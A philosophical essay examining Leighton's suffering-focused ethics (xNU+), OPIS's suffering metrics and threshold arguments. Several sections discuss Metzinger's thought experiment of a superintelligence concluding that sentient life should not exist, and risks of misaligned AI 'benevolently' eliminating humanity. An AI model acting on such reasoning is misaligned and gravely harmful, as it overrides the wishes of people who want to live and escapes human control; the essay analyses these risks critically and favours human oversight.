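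Hardly anyone would reject the principles on this list. People disagree about what to do when those principles conflict, and a permanent system of values would have to settle that. A classical utilitarian agrees that agony is terrible but thinks enough happiness could make it worth allowing. Locking in xNU+ would permanently rule out that trade-off.

Moral uncertainty gives Leighton some support. MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord have written that no reasonable moral view makes relieving suffering less important than promoting happiness, while some plausible views make it more important. Someone who is unsure which view is right should therefore give suffering at least a little extra weight. Weak negative utilitarians do this, but it is a much weaker position than the claim that no amount of happiness could ever outweigh extreme suffering. DiGiovanni, who is sympathetic to the stronger view,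 also denies that a tiny credence in it is enough to make extreme suffering everyone's top priority.

The case for entrenching a ban on torture is therefore much stronger than for entrenching Leighton's whole ranking, since nearly every moral view would accept the ban and a mistake in the ranking could never be corrected. Leighton also has no good answer to MacAskill's point about races. Leighton asks whether we wouldn't want to lock in compassion, but a government with very different values could ask the same about its own values.

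### People who might act on the view

The Palm Springs bombing shows that ideas related to negative utilitarianism can reach someone prepared to use violence. Torres finds that most people who think extinction would be an improvement reject killing as a way to bring it about. Exceptions include the Gaia Liberation Front, which has urged a lone individual or small group to release engineered pathogens. The group wants to protect the environment, so the danger extends beyond people who worry about suffering.

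Some people who aren't pessimists might also accept human extinction. *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary on the beliefs of people who work at AI companies, warns that classical utilitarians there might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI would be morally superior and the universe would be better without us. This is one person's estimate, and people who are comfortable with extinction aren't necessarily working towards it. But it suggests that the replacement argument against classical utilitarianism has practical relevance too.

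This weakens the worry as a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism, but OPIS still has to be careful about how it communicates its message. A slogan such as "existence does not justify extreme suffering" spreads more easily than the qualification, marked by the plus sign, that is supposed to accompany it.

### An AI that decides we should not exist

Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that is better than us at every kind of thinking, including moral thinking, and fully respects the values we gave it. It discovers that sentient beings suffer far more than they realise. An evolved readiness to do almost anything to go on living, which Metzinger calls existence bias, keeps them from noticing. The AI also finds that we treat suffering as more urgent than happiness, and infers that we value minimising suffering more highly than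 we had recognised. Knowing also that nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet, and decides to act benevolently.

Metzinger leaves open what the AI would do next. He notes that anti-natalists generally oppose killing, so the AI might only try to persuade us to stop having children. It might even help us change our brains so that our lives became worth living. But he predicts that if it did recommend non-existence, humans would immediately declare war on it. He offers the scenario as a tool for thinking, assigns it no probability, and says that its premise about how much we suffer may be false.

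The scenario is awkward for Leighton, who wants xNU+ embedded in artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities). He accepts much of the machine's reasoning, and in *Pragmatically reframing ethics* he says that his own perspective resists what Metzinger calls "existence bias". He would stop short of the machine's conclusion because of the "+", but whether the AI would do the same depends largely on how its designers understood the "+".

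Lukas Gloor argues in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* that the outcome depends on choices made before the AI starts to reason, because there is no uniquely correct way to teach a machine ethics. If the AI infers our values from what we choose, it will never conclude that wanting to live is a bias. If it works out what better-informed versions of ourselves would want, its designers must first decide how to resolve our contradictions. They could also forbid the anti-natalist conclusion in advance, but that would mean treating the preference for existence as something we refuse to question.

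Gloor is right that Metzinger's machine does not simply discover the truth about our values, but this makes the choice of its instructions more important. An AI that respected people's wish to live only because they would not accept anything else would have no reason to spare them once it could end all life painlessly. Its designers could prevent this by telling it never to kill people who want to live, however much suffering that would prevent. The AI could still persuade everyone to stop having children without breaking that rule.

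Pearce (2026), who aims to abolish suffering through biotechnology, lists a superintelligence with the goal of abolishing suffering as a potential existential risk in *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes*. He also lists a classical utilitarian superintelligence, because it might convert everything within reach into matter that feels maximum pleasure. He proposes writing the sanctity of all sentient life into law and computer code. To guard against the first risk, that rule must hold even when killing would reduce suffering, so a strict negative utilitarian could adopt it only as a precaution.

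### "Benevolent" elimination as a danger

Leighton now lists something very like Metzinger's outcome among the dangers of AI. In July 2026, Leighton and David Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, argued that policymakers have largely overlooked the suffering AI could cause. They divide the risks into three categories:

- **Human misuse of AI**, such as mass surveillance and repression, or making factory farming more efficient.
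- **Uncontrolled misaligned AI**, which might exploit humans as resources or inflict suffering to make them comply.
- **Uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values**, which might make today's neglect of suffering permanent, spread factory farming or replicate lives full of severe, chronic suffering.

They consider the last category especially neglected. In their view, an AI that faithfully adopted society's present values would preserve and amplify our moral blind spots. They urge policymakers and developers to prioritise preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep AI under responsible human control, and pursue international cooperation centred on compassionate values.

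Leighton and Veldran list the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life (their quotation marks) among the dangers of misaligned AI. Most of the other dangers are bad because someone suffers, but a quick and painless elimination would end suffering. A real attempt might well be slow, terrifying or incomplete. That is a strong reason to fear it, but it is an objection only to how the AI carries out the elimination. Calling the AI misaligned doesn't explain why the elimination would be bad either. It only means that the AI does something people don't want, and Leighton and Veldran think that what people want can be badly flawed.

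Leighton has written that if an AI ever takes over, it should strive to eradicate extreme suffering without posing a threat to humans or unduly constraining their liberties. Whether xNU+ supports that limit depends on what the "+" is. If it is a moral principle, xNU+ explains why painlessly eliminating humanity would be wrong. If it is only a concession to human psychology, we would still resist the AI, but xNU+ wouldn't explain why the result would be bad. Human control is a sensible safeguard on either reading because it leaves the decision with people, most of whom want to live.

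### Cooperating with people who value other things

Vinding argues, largely for practical reasons, that people who give priority to suffering should cooperate with people who don't. Few people share this priority, so its supporters will achieve little if everyone else opposes them, and conflict between powerful groups could itself cause enormous suffering. Almost everyone also wants less agony in the world, which leaves a lot of room for agreement.

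On AI, Gloor suggests aiming for a future that has the broadest possible support, contains comparatively little suffering and has safeguards against catastrophic failure. He thinks the need for broad support most probably rules out universal anti-natalism. He would also accept a near-utopia in which some beings still suffer seriously, because the realistic alternatives include futures with astronomical suffering. Leighton could accept such a future as a compromise, but not on the grounds that its happiness makes up for its suffering.

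The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* takes a similar approach. It proposes a field of research into whether existing proposals, such as better monitoring of AI systems or international agreements, also reduce suffering, and how to change them if they don't. Researchers would pay particular attention to animals, the long-term future and artificial minds, which most work on AI governance neglects. People can support this without accepting a lexical threshold, since virtually every plausible moral theory treats suffering as important.

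DiGiovanni thinks the value of reducing extinction risk is uncertain enough that altruists should look for better uses of their effort, such as reducing s-risks. But he firmly rejects trying to increase extinction risk. He argues that doing so would discredit the effort to reduce suffering, betray people with other values, and make catastrophes short of extinction more likely. It would also ignore moral uncertainty and common sense.

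These reasons are practical, like Vinding's for not trying to destroy the world, so they don't answer the case of the imaginary button, where a philosopher can stipulate that the results are certain and there are no side effects. Nobody making a real decision about AI can assume these things, so DiGiovanni's reasons apply to every such decision.

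## Can extreme suffering be measured and marked off?

A health ministry that wants to prioritize extreme suffering has to know where it occurs, how much there is and what counts as extreme. Leighton thinks the standard statistics hide all of this, and he has proposed two new ones. They depend on people's ratings of their own suffering, which may not be reliable enough. They also depend on a line between extreme and less extreme suffering, and it is hard to say why that line should matter so much.

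### What the usual health metrics leave out

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) instead count losses, adding the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness, where each year of illness is multiplied by a disability weight between 0 and 1. The newer WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one year.

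In *From Ethics to Action*, a chapter of *The Tango of Ethics*, Leighton objects that none of these directly measures suffering. Anencephaly, in which a baby lacks part of the brain, is completely disabling but apparently causes no suffering. A disease that brings hours of agony but lets the patient function between attacks gets a disability weight that hardly conveys how bad the agony is. Researchers set these weights by asking healthy people to compare conditions they don't have. If a patient kills herself to escape her pain, the years of life she loses can add more to the DALY total than the pain did.

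Leighton also argues that adding up QALYs across a population could favour several people with a terrible chronic illness over one healthy person. He admits that this is more a theoretical criticism than a description of how economists use QALYs. His complaint about WELLBYs, which has more practical force, is that every point counts the same, so lifting ten people from 8 to 9 scores higher than lifting one person from 1 to 9.

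A Lancet commission on pain relief proposed a suffering-adjusted life year in 2018. Leighton would exclude years lost to death and count only Years Lived with Suffering (YLS), weighted by how bad the suffering is. He objects to mixing intensities in one figure, so he adds two more measures. Years Lived with Severe Suffering (YLSS) count time at about 7 out of 10 and above, and Days Lived with Extreme Suffering (DLES) count time at about 9 and above. He uses days for the second because even a few hours at that level matter.

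Suppose one patient suffers at 9.5 for three hours a day for thirty days and is well for the rest of the year. Her 90 hours come to 3.75 DLES but only about 0.01 YLSS. Another patient spends the whole year at 7.5, which makes 1 YLSS and no DLES. If only YLSS is used, the first patient's suffering barely counts. Leighton wants DLES to show suffering like hers, and says he doesn't aim for a major shift of resources away from people who suffer moderately.

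### What 485 people reported

OPIS's *How to quantify global human suffering*, published in December 2025, describes a first attempt to collect such figures. OPIS ran an online survey from September 2024 to March 2025 and recruited 485 people, partly through patient groups. Each person picked up to three conditions that had caused some of their worst suffering, from a list of more than 110. They then estimated how much of a year they had spent at 4 and above, 7 and above, and 9 and above. The survey produced 595 usable reports. Respondents also rated how they felt while taking it.

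Cluster headache is the best test of the method, because 45 people gave usable durations and the attacks follow a known pattern. OPIS compares their answers with researcher Alfredo Parra's model of the attacks and with its own simplified scenario. The worldwide figure for the scenario is based on the same assumption OPIS uses for the survey, that about one person in 2,000 has the condition in a given year.

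| Estimate for cluster headache | DLES per patient per year | DLES worldwide per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' recall in the survey | 112 | About 500 million |
| Leighton's simplified scenario | About 17 | About 70 million |
| Parra's model of attacks | About 1 | About 3 to 5 million |

In the scenario, no patient has effective treatment and every patient has three hours of severe attacks a day. Most have them for three months a year, which adds up to 11 days of extreme suffering. The 15 to 20 percent with the chronic form have them all year, for a total of 45 days. Parra's figure is much lower because he allows for milder attacks and for treatments that make attacks less frequent.

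Parra also counts only pain, whereas the survey asked about suffering of every kind. One respondent described a mortal fear, between attacks, of the next one, and that fear can be part of the 112 days. But OPIS also thinks people overestimated, by assigning whole blocks of time to the level they had reached only at the peaks. The answers support this, since respondents put 84 percent of their severe suffering at 9 or above, compared with about 30 percent in Parra's model. Recruitment probably raised the average further, because people who join patient groups and choose a condition as one of their worst tend to have bad cases.

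Asking people how they feel right now avoids errors of memory, but someone is unlikely to fill in a form during an attack. Of 42 people who had cluster headache at the time and listed it first, four rated their suffering at that moment at 9 or 10. If that share held all year, it would mean about 35 days at that level, though four people are far too few to rely on. OPIS concludes that the true average is probably several times lower than 112, but less than ten times lower, which would still be more than ten times as high as Parra's.

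Estimates of the world total for cluster headache differ a hundredfold, so it cannot be ranked reliably against other causes of extreme suffering. Selection makes estimates even less reliable for conditions that vary more from person to person. Of the 230 respondents who had experienced loneliness, only 11 chose it as a major source of suffering, and the nine with usable answers averaged 90 days a year at 9 or above. That average cannot be used to estimate a total for all lonely people, but it does show that loneliness can be far worse than most people imagine.

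The survey gives better support to Leighton's criticism of life satisfaction as a measure. People with cluster headache rated their satisfaction at 5.5 on average, compared with 4.8 for all respondents, so a WELLBY analysis would not have revealed their condition. One reader objected that they may be fairly content, and that money should then go to people who say they aren't. Leighton replied that a positive outlook on one's life doesn't make the attacks less unbearable when they come. Both can be right, because how satisfied people are with their lives and how bad their attacks are are separate questions. Choosing which should guide spending is a moral decision that better data won't settle.

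### Whether one person's 9 is another's

Tinnitus came out slightly above cluster headache, at 119 days a year. The 13 people who chose it may have been in as bad a state for as long, or people whose worst experience is a constant ringing in the ears may use the top of the scale for something less intense. In an earlier study, people with cluster headache who had also had migraines, kidney stones or labour pain rated all of these much lower. OPIS suggests using such comparisons to adjust the averages for each condition. It warns against adjusting an individual patient's rating, because this could lead a doctor to underestimate that patient's suffering.

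Even one person's pain ratings may not be evenly spaced. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the most intense pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter for policy. They asked people on an online marketplace for paid tasks how many times worse their most painful experience had been than their second most painful. Of 97 serious respondents, 77 gave a clear answer about pain. The median answer was twice as bad, and a quarter said at least five times. If intensity halved with each step down the ranking, seven steps would cover more than a hundredfold range.

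Most people's scores out of 10 implied a smaller gap than this. Someone might score two pains at 10 and 8 but call the first three times as bad. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that people use the scale fairly evenly up to 8 or 9, then squeeze everything worse into the space left.

There is little evidence for the full range. The respondents compared only their two worst pains, so their answers don't show that intensity keeps halving for milder pains. Simulated answers drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution matched the real ones better than answers drawn from a normal distribution, but this assumes that people who say "five times worse" mean it literally. Twelve of the 77 gave their second-worst pain a higher score than their worst. The philosopher Michael Plant argues that people treat the steps on such scales as equal because that is the easiest way to be understood. In a pilot study by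 his institute, 56 percent said they did, but the study asked about life satisfaction, not pain.

Heavy tails would justify spending much more on the worst pain, but they wouldn't support Leighton's view that milder suffering can't add up to it, since enough mild pain would still outweigh any finite amount of extreme pain. They would also be a problem for DLES, which counts a day of pain at 9 and a day at 10 as equal, even if pain at 10 is ten times as intense.

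### Numbers as names for categories

In a reply to a reader of the OPIS survey, Leighton says that the ratings can stand for categories, that the scale isn't linear, and that problems arise when people treat the points as units to add up. He sees no need to distinguish between levels of unbearable suffering when setting priorities, since all of it deserves very high priority.

He suggests changing the definition of 10 so that the top category means the same for everyone. The survey defined it as the "worst suffering imaginable, literally unbearable", and people's imaginations differ. He would keep only "literally unbearable", meaning that the suffering in principle overrides the will to go on living. This is an improvement because people can recognise this in themselves without knowing what the worst possible pain is like.

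It also creates a problem for DLES. If suffering becomes unbearable at 10, then suffering at 9 is still bearable, yet DLES counts it as extreme. Leighton would have to move the cut-off to 10 or say that unbearable suffering starts at 9. The will to live also depends on more than how intense the suffering is. One respondent wrote of depression, "The suffering is not severe, but it leads to suicidal ideations." This suggests that long, dull misery can wear down the will to live, just as agony can, although thinking about suicide is not the same as finding life unbearable. Some people in agony might want to keep living because they have children.

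Leighton keeps different intensities of suffering apart, but within the extreme category he still adds up time and people, much as a health economist would. The reader who prompted his remarks about categories also asked whether an hour of suffering on each of two days is worse than two hours on one day. DLES treats them as equal. It also treats one hour each for 24 people as equal to 24 hours for one person, although the person who suffers all day may be worn down in a way that nobody is after an hour.

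### From torture to mild pain in small steps

Even perfect measurement would leave the question of where extreme suffering begins. Philosophers press it with a sequence of small steps.

1. One person suffers at 10.0 for a day.
2. Ten people suffer at 9.9 for a day instead. They could barely tell the difference between 9.9 and 10.0, and there are ten times as many of them, so this seems worse.
3. Replace each of them with ten people at 9.8. Now a hundred people suffer almost as badly, which seems worse again.
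4. After 90 such steps, 10^90 people each have a day of mild pain at 1.0.

If each step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive (when C is worse than B and B is worse than A, C is worse than A), then the mild pains are worse than the torture. Leighton and Vinding reject this conclusion, just as they reject trading torture for pinpricks.

They could deny transitivity, as a few philosophers have, but Mogensen says he can't take that option seriously. Otherwise they have to find a step that doesn't make things worse. On Leighton's scale, that seems to be the step from 9.0 to 8.9. But if extreme suffering always comes first, a day at 9.0 for one person is worse than a day at 8.9 for any number of people. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in pain could matter so much.

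Ord makes a related argument with ratios. Suppose suffering at each level is at most k times as bad as suffering at the level just below. After n steps, the top level is at most kⁿ times as bad as the bottom one. If k is 2 and n is 90, that is about 10^27, which is still finite. Some amount of happiness can outweigh a pinprick, so if happiness keeps adding up, enough of it can outweigh agony. Ord says that to avoid this conclusion, a threshold theorist must accept one of three things: that a slightly more intense pain is infinitely worse, that one more pinprick can make things infinitely worse, or that there is some small gain in value that no amount of extra happiness could provide. He finds all three very unintuitive, though he can imagine someone accepting one if she had to.

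In the Center for Reducing Suffering's critique of Ord, Vinding answers that a lexical view needs none of them. Following Knutsson, he says the view claims only that some suffering is worse than any number of milder pains. Calling it "infinitely worse" is a further claim. Ord assumes that real numbers can represent how bad things are and that these numbers add up. Anyone who accepts both assumptions has already given up the lexical view.

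This is a good reply to Ord's ratios. A theorist could consistently describe each outcome with two numbers, one for extreme suffering and one for milder suffering, and compare the second only when the first is tied. But the version of the argument that multiplies the victims doesn't use ratios. It relies only on the judgement, at each step, that many more people suffering almost as badly is worse. The theorist also has to decide whether a day at 8.9 counts as extreme or milder suffering.

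Vinding adds that the threshold needn't be sharp. Losing a single hair never makes someone bald, yet some people are clearly bald. In the same way, 10 might be clearly extreme and 3 clearly not, with an unclear range between them. This is probably the best defence of a threshold. It avoids the absurd claim about 8.9 and 9.0, but it gives no guidance on suffering within the unclear range, and a statistic with a cut-off has to count every case in that range as either extreme or not.

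Vinding's own principle offers a less arbitrary line, because it gives priority to suffering that the sufferer finds beyond compensation. Somewhere in the sequence, a person's answer would change from "this could be made up to me" to "nothing could make up for this". That change gives us a reason to draw the line there, even if the pain has hardly increased. But people would change their answers at different points, so one person's day at 8.7 could take priority over a million people's days at 9.2 because the million were more stoical.

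Our reactions to huge numbers don't settle the question either way. Ord distrusts them because a million and a billion feel much the same to us, which psychologists call scope neglect. Vinding replies that our sense that small pains add up to something worse than agony is also an intuition, and no more trustworthy. He thinks the real case for a lexical view is the difference in kind between mild discomfort and intense suffering. Both have a point about the end of the sequence, where nobody can picture 10^90 people. But the problem for a sharp threshold is the comparison between one person at 9.0 and ten at 8.9, which doesn't require picturing a vast crowd.

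### An argument that leads to a threshold

If small steps make thresholds look absurd, Mogensen's argument makes them hard to avoid. It concerns whole lives. He starts from two claims that many people would accept:

- Some population of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion of them, is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.
- However many good lives we add to the world, adding enough lives that are not worth living alongside them makes the result worse than adding nobody.

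He also assumes that we can always rank two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it. It follows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Otherwise, some number of slightly bad lives would be at least as bad as one tortured life, and ten billion times that number would be at least as bad as ten billion tortured lives, which contradicts the first claim.

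However many wonderful lives we add, adding enough slightly bad lives with them makes the result worse than adding nobody. Replacing all the slightly bad lives with one tortured life makes it even worse. So no number of wonderful lives can make up for one tortured life.

Mogensen considers several ways to avoid this conclusion, which seems to favour extinction. One is to accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones. Another is to say that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. Giving up the assumption that we can always rank two populations helps very little, since enough tortured lives would still outweigh any amount of good.

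Anyone persuaded by the sequence of small steps will take the first way out, because the same steps lead from tortured lives to slightly bad ones. The argument therefore can't refute the view that all suffering adds up. But anyone who holds that view has to accept something most people find repugnant, so threshold views aren't the only ones with strange results.

But it gives DLES little support. A person with cluster headache can have dreadful attacks and still have a life worth living, in which case Mogensen's conclusion doesn't apply to her. To extend the conclusion from tortured lives to days of extreme suffering, Leighton would need a separate argument that the good parts of a life can't make up for its worst hours.

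### Running the two measures side by side

Leighton uses YLSS and DLES in parallel so he never has to convert one into the other. This is enough for many purposes. If a health ministry learns that a rare disease causes thousands of days of agony, it can act on that without a theory of value. A cut-off at 9 is no more objectionable in a statistic than a poverty line, as long as nobody thinks life changes completely at the line.

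The cut-offs still cause trouble when someone uses the figures to judge a treatment. A drug that brought patients down from 9.0 to 8.9 would remove all their DLES, though they would hardly notice. A drug that brought patients from 8.9 to 7.0 would be a great relief but change neither DLES nor YLSS. Only the weighted YLS would reflect that improvement, and Leighton distrusts combined figures of that kind.

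It is harder to decide what to do when the measures disagree. Suppose a ministry can afford to prevent either 100 days at 9.0 for a few patients or 1,000 years at 8.9 for many others. Helping the few prevents more DLES, while helping the many prevents more YLSS. If DLES always comes first, the ministry must help the few, even if that prevents only a single day at 9.0. If enough YLSS can outweigh DLES, there is an exchange rate after all, and enough severe suffering can be worse than extreme suffering. If neither measure has priority, the two figures don't settle which group the ministry should help.

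Uncertainty makes strict priority even harder to apply. Mogensen notes the philosopher Michael Huemer's objection that lexical views lead to absurd results when risk is involved. Almost any health policy has some tiny chance of preventing or causing a day of extreme suffering. If even the smallest such chance takes priority, the ministry will never address severe suffering. To avoid this, Leighton needs to set another threshold, below which a chance is too small to count.

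Parallel measures therefore postpone the problem, though in practice they can often do so for a long time. For patients who want to beat their heads against a wall, an untreated cluster headache attack is far above the borderline, and a ministry can relieve it with existing treatments without abandoning a million people at 8.9. Leighton can defend giving such cases high priority without saying exactly where extreme suffering begins, but to defend the stronger claim that no amount of lesser suffering could ever matter more, he has to say what happens near the line.
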